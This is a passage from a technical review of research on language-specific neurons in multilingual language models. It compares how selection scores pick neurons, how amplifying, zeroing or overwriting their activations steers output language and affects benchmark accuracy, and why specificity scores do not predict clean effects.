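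The last column shows roughly how noisy the ratings are. Zeroing random neurons should have no systematic effect, yet it moved the ratings by as much as 0.26. Only the Spanish gain of 0.51 is well above that, while the Chinese gain of 0.27 barely exceeds it. The ratings are therefore good evidence that amplification did no serious harm here, but weaker evidence that it improved the answers.

### Gains from adding to activations

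Gurgurov and colleagues report the most positive results on standard tests. They added mean activations, without any fine-tuning, in the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, and tested the models on translation, XQuAD, Belebele and XNLI. Amplifying the neurons of the test's own language usually helped, with improvements of up to 10–20%. Amplifying another language's neurons was harmless or modestly helpful for most language pairs, especially within the Romance and Germanic families. Results on Belebele and XNLI were more mixed, with some losses when the two languages were unrelated.

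Their translation prompts named the target language, so these gains can't be dismissed in the way that gains from prompts that didn't name it can. By contrast, Kojima and colleagues found losses when the prompt named the language, and Rahmanisa and colleagues found a small average loss in their tests. Both of those teams overwrote activations.

Some of the gains may have come just from steering making the models give permitted answers more often. On XNLI, where guessing gives 33%, unsteered Mistral Nemo scored between 32.7% and 34.9% in all 15 languages, which is no better than chance. Unsteered Llama 3.1 scored 28.9% in Hindi and 13.0% in Urdu. A score as low as the one in Urdu usually means that the model often failed to give one of the permitted answers.

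This would also explain why Hindi and Urdu gained disproportionately from amplifying the neurons of almost any language. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the neurons may encode several things at once. But if the model was mainly failing to answer in the required format, many different disturbances might have helped, and the gain would be weak evidence about its understanding of Urdu. Counting the usable answers before and after steering would show whether this was the case.

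### Why do the two studies disagree?

Mondal and colleagues found that self-intervention mostly lowered scores, while Gurgurov and colleagues found that it mostly raised them, even though both groups used the same two base models and had two tests in common. Gurgurov and colleagues offer three reasons for the difference: they covered more varied languages, added to activations instead of overwriting them, and didn't fine-tune the models.

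The choice of languages can explain only part of the difference between the two studies, because their results also differ for Hindi, which both include. Gurgurov and colleagues report unusually large gains in Hindi, whereas overwriting in the fine-tuned models changed Hindi XNLI accuracy by +0.2 points in Llama 3.1 and −6.3 in Mistral Nemo with LAPE neurons. A direct comparison isn't possible for many languages, because the later study selected no neurons for Vietnamese or Urdu.

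The second explanation is plausible, since adding preserves the differences between tokens that overwriting erases. Gurgurov and colleagues compared the two methods only by how often the model switched language. They didn't overwrite activations on XQuAD or XNLI, so their finding that adding steers better doesn't show whether it also protects accuracy.

Rahmanisa and colleagues overwrote activations without fine-tuning, so their results provide indirect evidence on the last two explanations. Their self-interventions neither caused a collapse like the one in Chinese question answering nor produced consistent gains. So overwriting isn't always destructive, and leaving out fine-tuning isn't enough to make amplification useful. But they used different models and tests, so this doesn't rule out either explanation for the disputed results.

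Fine-tuning also changed how much room the models had to improve. The table gives their scores before any steering, as accuracy for XNLI and F1 for XQuAD:

| Model, test and language | Fine-tuned on English examples | Not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 28.9 |
| Mistral Nemo, XNLI, Hindi | 76.1 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1, XQuAD, Hindi | 64.1 | 46.0 |
| Mistral Nemo, XQuAD, Hindi | 66.9 | 38.7 |
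| Llama 3.1, XQuAD, Chinese | 77.5 | 35.5 |
| Mistral Nemo, XQuAD, Chinese | 74.9 | 27.6 |

The fine-tuned models had already been trained to give the kind of answer the test required, so steering had few mistakes of format or language left to correct, but it could still disrupt correct answers. The models without fine-tuning did badly, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the language itself, so almost any push toward a usable answer could help. If this explanation is right, both sets of results are correct, and neither shows that amplification improves a model's command of a language.

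Other differences may also matter. Mondal and colleagues stored the models' weights at a reduced precision of 4 bits per number. Gurgurov and colleagues tried five shares of neurons, from 1% to 5%, and reported selected results at 4% or 5%. If they chose the most favourable settings, the gains look larger than they would for a setting fixed in advance.

No study has yet tested any of the three explanations by changing one factor at a time and measuring accuracy. A fairly simple experiment would be to add to the activations of Llama 3.1's Hindi and Chinese neurons in one run and overwrite them in another, both with and without fine-tuning. Counting unusable and wrong-language answers separately would show whether a higher score came from better answers.

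## Do the selected neurons stand for a language, a script or a language family?

A selection score marks a neuron as French because the neuron behaves differently on French text. But French differs from Chinese in script, vocabulary and grammar, and resembles Spanish in all three. The neuron may therefore respond to French itself, to its script, or to something Romance languages share. If the label "language-specific" is accurate, the neurons selected for different languages should hardly overlap, and those selected for one language should stay much the same when its script changes.

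### How much the lists overlap

Published overlap figures range from almost nothing to about three quarters:

| Study | Score | Model | Languages compared | Pair | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | AP | XGLM, 564 million | 6 | Chinese and Japanese | 1.4% |
| Kojima and colleagues | AP | XGLM, 564 million | 6 | French and Chinese | 4.7% |
| Kojima and colleagues | AP | BLOOM, 560 million | 6 | French and Spanish | 8.4% |
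| Tang and colleagues | LAPE | Not named | 7 | Chinese and Japanese | About 25% |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | LAPE | Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | Swedish and Danish | About 75% |

Kojima and colleagues conclude that the overlap between any two languages' neurons is below 5%. This holds for the XGLM model in their main table, but not for French and Spanish in two of their three BLOOM models. Most of the neurons that Gurgurov and colleagues select for Swedish are also selected for Danish, though the exact share is uncertain. They count 290 shared neurons and report this as 76.3% of the Swedish list and 74.7% of the Danish one, but the list lengths in their appendix, 420 and 431, give 69% and 67%.

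Much of the gap between the studies comes from how they score neurons. The AP score compares one language with all the others, so neurons shared between languages score lower. Suppose a neuron is equally active on French and Spanish texts and inactive on the other four languages. When the 3,000 texts are sorted by its activation, the top 1,000 are half French and half Spanish, so its AP score for French is only about 0.5, and it ranks below any neuron that separates French more cleanly. LAPE instead assigns a neuron to every language in which it passes the activity threshold. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Tang and colleagues made about 34,500 assignments for about 23,000 neurons, or 1.5 languages per neuron. Gurgurov and colleagues' lists for 21 languages average about 2.2 languages per neuron, if the lists contain a full 1% of the model's neurons.

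The AP overlaps are also hard to interpret because each list of 2,000 combines the neurons that are most active on a language with those that are least active on it. A neuron whose activation rises on French and falls on Chinese can therefore count as shared, although steering toward the two languages would push it in opposite directions. This may be why French shares more neurons with Chinese (93) than with Spanish (57) in the small XGLM model. Chinese and Japanese share 27, not many more than the roughly 18 that two random lists would share.

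Suppression shows more directly whether two languages depend on the same neurons. When Tang and colleagues zeroed one language's neurons in Llama 2 70B, GPT-4's ratings fell for related languages too:

| Neurons set to zero | French answers | Spanish answers | Chinese answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 | 2.86 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 | 2.56 |
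| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Japanese | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.21 | 1.84 |

Zeroing the Spanish neurons harmed the French answers almost as much as zeroing the French ones did. Chinese and Japanese answers also depended on each other's neurons, but less. In this model, many neurons on the French list are evidently needed for Spanish answers too.

### What a close relative does to the LAPE score

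Tang and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on the comparison set that Mondal and colleagues criticized in LAPE. A small example shows how much it matters. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Swedish tokens and on 2% of the tokens in each of English, Chinese and Arabic. Its LAPE score is 0.40. The experimenter then adds a fifth language:

| Languages compared | Swedish share | Share of the added language | LAPE |
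|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish, English, Chinese, Arabic | 0.91 | – | 0.40 |
| The same and Korean, firing on 2% | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| The same and Danish, firing on 55% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The neuron is the same in all three rows. It looks specific to Swedish when Danish is left out, but is clearly a neuron for both languages when Danish is included. If its score of 0.91 is above the cut-off for the lowest scores, the neuron drops off the Swedish list. If the score is below the cut-off, the neuron goes on both lists, because it fires often enough in both languages.

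Selection tends to keep neurons shared by a few related languages when the set includes many languages. A neuron that fires equally often in Swedish, Danish and Norwegian and never in other languages scores log 3, or 1.10. The highest possible score is 1.95 with seven languages but 3.04 with 21, so a neuron shared by a small family still looks selective in the larger set. A low overlap figure may therefore mean only that the experiment left out closely related languages. No two of the six languages in the AP study are as closely related as Danish and Swedish.

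Gurgurov and colleagues found that languages within the Germanic and Romance families shared the most neurons, while languages with non-Latin scripts shared few with those written in the Latin alphabet. They read these clusters as a sign of linguistic relatedness but note that similar spelling could also produce them. Swedish and Danish, for example, are closely related and have similar spelling, so their overlap fits both explanations.

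### The same language in another script

To separate language from script, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, changed only the script of their test sentences. They took parallel sentences in 11 languages, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean, and used a program to convert the non-Latin ones into Latin letters. One version kept the diacritics (marks such as the line over a long vowel) and the other removed them. The Hindi word for water, पानी, becomes "pānī" in the first and "pani" in the second. They then ran LAPE separately on the original and romanized texts and compared the neurons it selected. They did the same with features from sparse autoencoders.

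They measured agreement between two lists, A and B, with the Jaccard similarity:

J = (neurons in both A and B) ÷ (neurons in A or B or both)

J is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no neurons in common. For partly overlapping lists, it is lower than the percentage of neurons they share. For example, two lists of equal length that share half their neurons have a J of 1/3.

The similarity between a language's original and romanized lists averaged about 0.11 for Llama 3.2 1B and about 0.25 for Llama 3 8B. On the same scale, the similarity between the Swedish and Danish lists from Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.52. By this measure, Swedish and Danish, which both use the Latin alphabet, have more neurons in common than a single language has, on average, across two scripts, although the studies used different texts and sets of languages. Even removing the diacritics from already romanized text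 changed much of the list.

Tokenization explains some of this, since पानी and "pani" enter the model as different tokens. If it explained everything, the lists should converge in later layers, because earlier layers could have connected both spellings with the same word. In Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose to only about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16.

The romanized lists also had almost nothing in common with the English list. This rules out a simple version of the script explanation, in which the neurons detect an alphabet. If they did, French and German neurons would hardly differ. Most selected neurons are better described as responding to the letter sequences, or tokens, typical of a language in its usual spelling. Swedish and Danish share many of these tokens, while Hindi in Devanagari shares none with Hindi in Latin letters.

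In another test, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the spelling but destroys most of the grammar. The lists changed much less, with a similarity of about 0.6 overall and often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. Most of the neurons therefore don't depend on word order. If the program split sentences at spaces, though, shuffling would hardly have altered Chinese, Japanese or Thai, so the stability of their lists may be weak evidence. Shuffling also preserves the vocabulary, so this test can't distinguish neurons that respond to spelling from neurons that respond to words.

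### How far the script result can be trusted

A model that can't read romanized text might not recognize it as the same language at all. Verma and colleagues checked this by having the models translate both versions into English, and scored the results with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference translation:

| Language | Llama 3.2 1B, original script | Llama 3.2 1B, romanized | Llama 3 8B, original script | Llama 3 8B, romanized |
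|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Korean | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

They conclude that the larger models understand romanized text but still process it with separate neurons. The Russian scores support this, and the Hindi scores do to some extent. The Japanese and Korean scores don't, so for those languages the neuron lists may differ only because the model doesn't understand the romanized text. The larger Llama model understood romanized text better, and its lists for the two scripts were more similar, so a model that understood both scripts equally well might use mostly the same neurons for them.

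The neurons LAPE selects for a language also depend on the scripts of the other languages in the comparison. Verma and colleagues found a group of neurons that LAPE selects for English only when the other languages are in their original scripts, even though the English text stays the same. A neuron that fires on Latin letters would behave this way, because it would distinguish English from text in Devanagari or Cyrillic but not from romanized text. This supports the view that script affects the lists, but it also means that a neuron can leave a language's list without any change in how it responds to that language. Recording how the original Hindi neurons respond to romanized Hindi would avoid this problem, as would testing a language that people already write in two alphabets, such as Serbian.

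A minority of neurons stayed on a language's list in both scripts. Verma and colleagues used published descriptions of the languages to test whether each neuron's average activation in a language predicted that language's family, grammar or sound system. The neurons selected in both scripts predicted these properties best, which makes them the best candidates for representing something more abstract than spelling. However, the test covered few languages and many properties, so some of the matches will be due to chance.

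### What changing these neurons did

The same researchers then intervened on Hindi text. They replaced the activations of selected neurons with the neurons' averages on English, and divided the resulting perplexity by the perplexity of the unmodified model. A ratio of 1 means no change:

| Model | Neurons selected only in Devanagari | Neurons selected in both scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.31 | 1.05 |
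| Llama 3 8B | 7.74 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.68 | 2.23 |

In the two Llama models, replacing the same number of random neurons gave ratios between 0.95 and 0.99. The Devanagari neurons clearly had a much larger effect, but there were probably several times as many of them as neurons selected in both scripts. In Gemma, by contrast, the neurons selected in both scripts had the larger effect.

The ratios are weak evidence of whether the Hindi got better or worse. Verma and colleagues attribute the 0.31 to the smaller Llama switching to fluent English, which is more predictable for the model, and the 7.74 to the larger one sometimes switching to other languages, such as Bengali. The underlying perplexities are also suspiciously high. The printed differences imply that the unmodified Llama 3.2 1B has a perplexity above 2,000 on ordinary English sentences, where well under 100 would be normal.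 The generated texts are therefore better evidence than the ratios, and they show that replacing script-bound neurons can change the output language.

The paper draws two incompatible conclusions from these results. Its main text says that neurons unaffected by a change of script are needed for stable generation, while its appendix says that they are not causally important and that neurons tied to a particular script matter most. The Llama results fit the appendix better, and the Gemma results fit the main text.

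Verma and colleagues zeroed the neurons that LAPE selects for a language whether or not the words are shuffled. These are most of the neurons it ordinarily selects for that language. In Llama 3.2 1B, this multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.8, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. The model also began to mix scripts within words, as in "किरायedारों", a half-Latin spelling of the Hindi word for tenants. Gemma 2 2B also mixed scripts within words, in both Hindi and Chinese. Zeroing random neurons, or neurons selected only with normal word order, didn't produce such words.

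The Llama 2 example, in which the name of Mount Everest mixed Chinese and Latin characters, lacked these controls. They show that the selected neurons help keep a word in one script. But the experiment only suppressed neurons, so it doesn't explain why amplifying them also sometimes produces mixed-script words.

### Steering between similar languages

If two languages share neurons or spellings, amplifying one language's neurons may also promote the other. The clearest case is the exception that Kojima and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B. When the prompt named Japanese, amplifying the Chinese neurons raised Chinese output from 0% to 96%. When the prompt named German, it raised Chinese output to only 2%, so the effect depended on the prompt naming Japanese.

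The output was usable Chinese, with a BLEU of 14.9 against Chinese references. When the prompt named no language, the model wrote Chinese 76% of the time and scored 11.5. If the non-Chinese outputs scored close to zero, the Chinese translations scored about the same in both cases.

Kojima and colleagues suggest that Chinese and Japanese neurons have similar firing patterns in this model, where the two lists of neurons overlap more than any other pair. They add that the overlap isn't always high in other models. Shared characters could also explain the result, even without shared neurons. A request for Japanese already makes many Chinese characters probable, because Japanese uses them too, so a weak intervention may be enough to make the first few words Chinese. Amplifying Japanese neurons under a prompt that asks for Chinese would help to show whether the effect is symmetrical, as it should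 be if shared neurons are the only cause.

Steering between Indonesian and Malay, which are even closer, succeeded only about half the time on the lenient Language Steering Shift of Rahmanisa and colleagues. If amplification raises the logits of both the Malay and the Indonesian answer by 2, both become more probable, but the gap between their log-probabilities, which the test measures, stays the same. Small differences between the two increases would then decide whether the gap rises or falls, so one would expect a success rate of about one half. Shared vocabulary may also lower the success rate, because when the correct answer is the same word in both languages, the gap is always zero and can't rise.

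Overlap also causes a conflict in methods that suppress the source language's neurons while amplifying the target's. About two thirds of the Danish neurons are also Swedish neurons. If the question is in Swedish and the answer should be in Danish, the program would both suppress and amplify these shared neurons, and the outcome would depend on which change it applied last.

However, steering can still work when related languages share neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues found such sharing in both Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, but in *CLaS-Bench*, steering toward Danish mostly failed in Llama and almost always worked in Aya.

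### Removing the shared neurons

Xie and colleagues found no consistent improvement from amplifying only the neurons that the target language doesn't share with English. They tested this in the runs in which they also zeroed the English neurons. In most cases, the models used the wrong language more often and gave worse answers.

The test is weak evidence about the effect of overlap, because there was hardly any overlap to remove. Xie and colleagues used the AP score to select 2,000 neurons per language, as Kojima and colleagues had done. In the base version of Llama 2 7B, the English list shares only 11 neurons with each of the Chinese and Japanese lists. In the 13B version, it shares 9 with the Chinese list and 18 with the Japanese list. If the chat versions are similar, the filter removed less than 1% of the neurons, so zeroing about 2,000 English neurons is the likelier cause of the extra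 errors.

English is the most common stray language in steered text, as in "Time管理", yet it shares very few selected neurons with Chinese or Japanese. Shared neurons therefore don't explain stray English words well, though they better explain confusion between related languages, such as Danish with Swedish or Malay with Indonesian.

For such pairs, the filter would have to remove neurons that the target shares with its relative, which Xie and colleagues didn't test. That could remove most of the target's neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Danish shares 290 of its 431 neurons with Swedish, and some of the remaining 141 are probably Norwegian neurons as well.

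## Why does a high specificity score not guarantee a clean effect?

Neurons shared by related languages may explain some confusion between those languages, but not a word like "Fortunetement" or worse translations into a language the model already writes. A more general reason is that the selection scores measure when a neuron is active, while the effect of amplifying it depends mainly on other things.

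### What the scores leave out

In a gated feed-forward layer, each neuron adds the product of three quantities to the internal state: its gate g (its entry in act(h W₁)), its linear factor u (its entry in h W₃) and its output vector w (its row of W₂). If an experimenter raises the gate from g to g′ and changes nothing else, the layer's output changes by

change = (g′ − g) · u · w

LAPE records only how often g is above zero. It doesn't include the size of the increase, u or w.

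Suppose steering raises a neuron's gate from 0.2 to 1.2 on two successive tokens, and u is 0.5 at the first and −0.5 at the second. Steering then adds 0.5 w to the layer's output at the first token and subtracts 0.5 w at the second. If w favours French words, the same amplification makes French more likely at the first token and less likely at the second.

A neuron's effect depends as much on its output vector w as on its activation. Reversing w would make the neuron push away from French, and multiplying w by 100 would make the push 100 times as strong. Neither change would alter the neuron's LAPE or AP score on a given text, because both scores are computed from its activations, which depend only on the text and the weights that come before w.

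To see what this means for the choice between a French and an English word, let d be the French word's scoring vector minus the English word's. If later layers changed nothing, the French word's lead in logits would grow by (g′ − g) · u · (w · d). The table uses invented numbers and raises every gate by 1:

| Neuron | LAPE | u | w · d | Change in the French word's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at one token | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
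| A, at the next token | 0.40 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | 2 | 0.8 | +1.6 |

Neuron C is the least specific by LAPE and has the largest effect.

When an experimenter amplifies thousands of neurons, some may push toward the target language and others away from it, which weakens the steering without reducing the side effects. Suppose 5,000 neurons each push the state by one unit, with a component of 0.1 toward or away from French and a component of almost 1 in an unrelated direction that differs from neuron to neuron. If all the neurons push toward French, the French components add up to 500. If 60% push toward French and 40% away, they add up to 100, and with an even split they cancel out. In every case, the unrelated components combine to a length of about 71, the square root of 5,000.

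### Where each study intervenes

The sign problem arises only when the experimenter changes the gate in a gated model and leaves u alone. BLOOM and XGLM use the ordinary feed-forward layer, which has no u. This difference, along with differences in training text and in the share of neurons changed, may help explain why text generated without a prompt was much easier to steer in those two models than in Llama 2.

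| Study | Value changed | Does u affect the direction of the push? |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Gate | Yes in Llama 2, no in BLOOM |
| Rahmanisa and colleagues | Gate | Yes |
| Kojima and colleagues, Xie and colleagues | Apparently the output of any weight matrix | For some units only |
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* | Gate, and in a further test the product of gate and u | Yes at the gate, no at the product |

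The entry for Kojima and colleagues is based on their neuron count for Llama 2 7B, which is 42,496 per layer. This matches the total for the four attention matrices (4 × 4,096), W₁ and W₃ (2 × 11,008) and W₂ (4,096). Some of their "neurons" are therefore gates, others are linear factors, and others are single coordinates of what a layer adds to the state. Overwriting a coordinate avoids the sign problem. Overwriting the linear factor u mostly avoids it too, because the change is multiplied by g, which is never far below zero. Xie and colleagues followed the same method.

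In Llama 3.1 8B, u is probably negative nearly as often as it is positive, since the product of gate and u is positive only about half the time. LAPE works poorly on that product, but the overlap score still identified selective neurons there, so an experimenter could use the product both to select neurons and to steer.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared neurons' input weights with the vectors they write in 12 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Some neurons add the direction they detect ("enrichment"), and others subtract it ("depletion"). In all 12 models, early to middle layers tended toward enrichment and later layers toward depletion. A depletion neuron that detected French could be highly active on French text while removing the French direction from the state, and LAPE would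 rank it as highly as a neuron that adds that direction. But this trend is across all neurons, not just language-specific ones. Amplifying late language-specific neurons often produces the target language, so those neurons can't mostly work against it.

The same paper also suggests why the problem might be smaller on text in the neuron's own language. Many neurons "double check", meaning that their gate and linear factor read different directions that represent roughly the same concept. A French neuron of this kind would usually have a positive u on French text, so raising its gate would strengthen what it already does. On an English prompt, u might be near zero or negative, so the same amplification would have little effect or the opposite effect. This would fit the finding that amplifying another language's neurons does more harm than amplifying those of the task's language, but testing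 it directly would require recording u on both kinds of text.

### Zero is not "off"

Suppression experiments usually set activations to zero on the assumption that an inactive neuron has an activation of zero. That holds for the older ReLU function, which turns every negative input into zero. Llama and Qwen2.5 use SiLU, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) writes as the input multiplied by its sigmoid:

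SiLU(x) = x · 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

| Input x | −6 | −3 | −1.28 | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| SiLU | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.28 | 0 | 2.86 |

A neuron with an input of −3 has an activation of −0.14, so setting it to zero raises it. If u is 2, the layer's output changes by 0.28 w. Each change is small, but the experimenter makes it in hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. Gemma 2 uses GELU, which can also be negative. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons in which these slightly negative values clearly matter, because they reverse the neuron's output.

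This helps explain why zeroing a language's neurons sometimes promoted that language on the Language Steering Shift. The table breaks that result down by language for Indonesian sentences, with ranges over the three small models that Rahmanisa and colleagues tested:

| Language whose neurons they changed | Set to zero | Set to the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84–100% | 5–34% |
| Italian | 83–89% | 14–39% |
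| French | 60–86% | 8–17% |
| Russian | 3–19% | 0–2% |
| Thai | 1% | 0–1% |
| Tamil | 0% | 0% |

For English, Italian and French, setting the neurons to zero seems to amplify them mildly, and setting each one to a value low in its usual range comes much closer to switching it off. Russian, Thai and Tamil are harder to explain this way, because their neurons should also rest slightly below zero while the model reads Indonesian. One possible reason is that the test scores the whole answer. Once the model has read the first token of a Tamil word, its Tamil neurons would normally be strongly active, so zeroing them would make the rest of the word less likely. Tamil answers probably have more tokens than French ones, which would make this effect larger. Scoring only the first token of each answer would test this explanation.

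With the less specific set of neurons from the same study, lowering the activations in some cases shifted more answers toward the language than raising them did. So for these neurons, whether an intervention amplifies or suppresses the activations doesn't predict whether the model will use the language more or less.

Zero is a particularly poor reference value for the English neurons that the overlap score found. Most of them have a negative mean activation on English text, so setting them to zero raises their activation. Their mean activation over the other languages is a better reference.

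### Reading a language and writing it

Researchers compute specificity scores while a model processes existing text. In a French sentence, both the current token and the next token the model has to predict are French. A neuron that recognizes French words can therefore have the same firing rate and LAPE score as a neuron that makes French words more likely. An experimenter who wants French output mainly needs the second kind.

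Amplifying a neuron that recognizes French might still help a little to produce French output. Later layers would receive a stronger signal that the text so far is French, and models tend to continue in the language of the text. But if the prompt is in English, that signal is false and could interfere with the model's understanding of the prompt.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that a neuron can identify a language well without having much influence over it. The paper traces which neurons contribute to a model's answers and uses AUROC to measure how well each one separates examples by language. AUROC is the probability that a neuron ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. One neuron in the last layers had an AUROC of 1.000 but a measured effect of 9.4%. Four others with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.96 had effects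 of about 1% to 1.6%. The paper found no single neuron that controlled the output language.

Neurons with small individual effects can still have a large effect together. The best objection to the reading explanation is that steering with whole lists often works, as it did in *CLaS-Bench*, so the lists must contain neurons that influence what the model writes. A minority of the neurons may still do most of the steering, while the rest mainly cause disturbance. If so, an experimenter could remove much of the list and keep most of the steering effect.

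Translation could separate the neurons involved in reading French from those involved in writing it. A model translating French into English reads French but writes English, while one translating into French has read only English when it starts to write. A neuron that is active on the French source text but not just before the first French output word is probably a reading neuron. After that first word, the model also reads its own French output, so reading and writing become harder to distinguish again.

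### Task content, parts of a language and polysemantic neurons

Mondal and colleagues, like several other researchers who found worse or altered answers, suspect that the selected neurons carry task content as well as language. Polysemantic neurons would explain this. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make the argument most directly in *Neural FOXP2*. Drawing on earlier research into superposition, they argue that one unit can encode language, topic and style together, so editing single neurons is unreliable. The evidence that this applies to language-specific neurons is mostly indirect. Researchers amplify hundreds or thousands of neurons, see that the answers get worse, and conclude that some of the neurons must have other functions. They rarely identify an individual neuron, show what else it responds to, and then show that amplifying it alone causes the corresponding error.

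Another possibility is that a high-scoring neuron handles something narrower than a language, rather than several unrelated things. According to the neuron descriptions in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the neuron with the perfect AUROC responds to Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes in religious or formal contexts. Others respond to connecting words, or to the position after certain Arabic tokens. The paper suggests that such neurons may handle subcategories of language processing, such as producing one part of speech in one language.

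Amplifying neurons like these at every token would promote prefixes where no prefix belongs, or connecting words in the middle of a phrase. When Kojima and colleagues overwrote too many neurons, the model's output collapsed into common short words in much this way. That result can be explained without polysemantic neurons, although they may well explain other damage. The same list includes one neuron that responds primarily to punctuation, yet has an AUROC of 0.917 for language. Its measured effect is about 1%, so it alone would do little harm.

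Saha and colleagues mention that general damage can also come from changing a few unusually large weights and activations, which have a disproportionate influence on a model. Changing even one can be destructive. An experimenter could check with little effort whether a list of language-specific neurons contains any of these outliers and repeat the steering without them.

### The same value at every token

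Overwriting a neuron with its mean erases the differences between tokens and can also set the neuron to an unnatural value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on one French token in ten and 0 on the others. Overwriting it with its mean, 0.5, keeps the average correct but gives the neuron a value it never has on French text. The neuron is then too active on nine tokens in ten and far too inactive on the tenth, where its high value may have helped to choose a particular word.

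*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* provides some evidence that those high values matter. Limiting large positive gate values in trained models of 9 and 30 million parameters reduced performance in both. The models were tiny and the experiment did not involve language-specific neurons, but the result suggests that a trained model can depend on rare, strong activations, which overwriting with a mean removes.

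Steering with a large constant vector can also weaken information that the vector doesn't directly change. Each layer rescales the internal state to a standard size before using it. If the state has a length of 10 and steering adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the new length is about 14. Rescaling shrinks the original state's contribution to about 71% of what it would have been without steering. The content of the question would then have less influence on the answer, even if every amplified neuron represented only French. Adding to activations instead of overwriting them doesn't prevent this.

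When Rahmanisa and colleagues overwrote the neurons with a constant, self-intervention, where the text is already in the target language, usually lowered perplexity slightly. A constant value can't be very harmful in itself if the model predicts ordinary text a little better with it. The harm may depend on how far the value is from the neuron's normal activation for that text. This distance is small when the text is already in the target language and large when it isn't.

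Taking the values from text that matches the task, instead of from Wikipedia articles or general sentences, also did not clearly help in two experiments. Rahmanisa and colleagues selected neurons on XWinograd, a set of pronoun puzzles, and amplified them on the same puzzles. They saw no improvement, though the dataset is so small that the selection may have been poor. Xie and colleagues selected neurons on the news summaries they were testing and found no consistent gain over selecting them on general texts.

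### Different scores choose different neurons

In Llama 3.1 8B, the sets of neurons chosen by LAPE and by the overlap score have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.15, about the same as Verma and colleagues found between the neurons for one language written in two different scripts. If both scores reliably found the neurons responsible for French, they should choose mostly the same ones.

Disagreement alone doesn't prove either score wrong, since a model may use far more neurons for French than any list contains. The results of removing the neurons' usual activity are more informative. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* measured the rise in the average negative log-probability per token on Wikipedia text, here converted into the factor by which perplexity grew:

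| Neurons whose activations the researchers replaced | Language tested | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| English neurons chosen by LAPE | English | No measurable change |
| English neurons chosen by the overlap score | English | 4.3 |
| Chinese neurons chosen by LAPE | Chinese | 1.4 |
| Chinese neurons chosen by the overlap score | Chinese | 1.01 |
| Neurons that the overlap score assigns to Chinese and Japanese together | Chinese | 3.5 |
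| Neurons that the overlap score assigns to Chinese and Japanese together | Japanese | 2.5 |

The neurons that LAPE selects as specific to English have little effect on English. The overlap score has the same problem with Chinese. Nearly all the neurons it associates with Chinese are shared with other languages, and the few classified as exclusively Chinese have almost no effect. A stricter specificity requirement can therefore exclude the neurons a language depends on most. The 232 neurons assigned to both Chinese and Japanese had a large effect, but amplifying them could easily promote either language.

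The overlap score also leaves out part of the formula for the effect. Suppose a neuron's activations lie between 0.02 and 0.03 on French and between 0.00 and 0.01 on everything else. The ranges never overlap, so the neuron gets the best possible score. But raising it from its usual value on English to its usual value on French changes its activation by only about 0.02, which will have no visible effect unless u or w is very large.

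The researchers compared several other measures of the difference between distributions. Measures that ignore the size of the gap, as the overlap score does, gave nearly identical sets of neurons. Measures that include the size, such as the Wasserstein distance (how far one distribution would have to move to become the other), gave different sets. Which neurons count as language-specific therefore depends on whether the score measures how cleanly the activations separate or how far apart they are. Of these two, only the distance appears in the formula for the effect, and even a perfect measure of it would leave out u and w.

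### The same score in different layers

A neuron in layer 10 and a neuron in layer 25 can have the same specificity score, but the later one is much closer to the choice of the next token. To test the effect of location, Rahmanisa and colleagues amplified the neurons of one layer at a time in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Averaged over languages, amplifying layer 19 shifted answers toward the target language most often, and amplifying layer 10 did so least often. Layers from the 15th to just before the last worked best. The first few layers sometimes worked, but less well, and the middle layers often produced no shift toward the target. Turkish was an exception, with its lowest result at layer 18.

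This fits the three-stage view, but a simpler explanation is that layers differ in how many language-specific neurons they have. Most of these neurons are near the ends of the network. If a middle layer has none for a given language, amplification there changes nothing, and the test counts the unchanged answer as a failure. A score of zero may then mean only that there was nothing to amplify. To separate the effect of location from the effect of number, an experimenter would have to amplify the same number of neurons in each layer and make their combined output equally large.

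The results also come from the Language Steering Shift, which counts even a tiny change in probability as a success. They show which layers can move the model toward a language, but not which can do so without damaging the text too much. The best layer for switching the language might also be the one where steering damages the text most.

### Tests that would separate the causes

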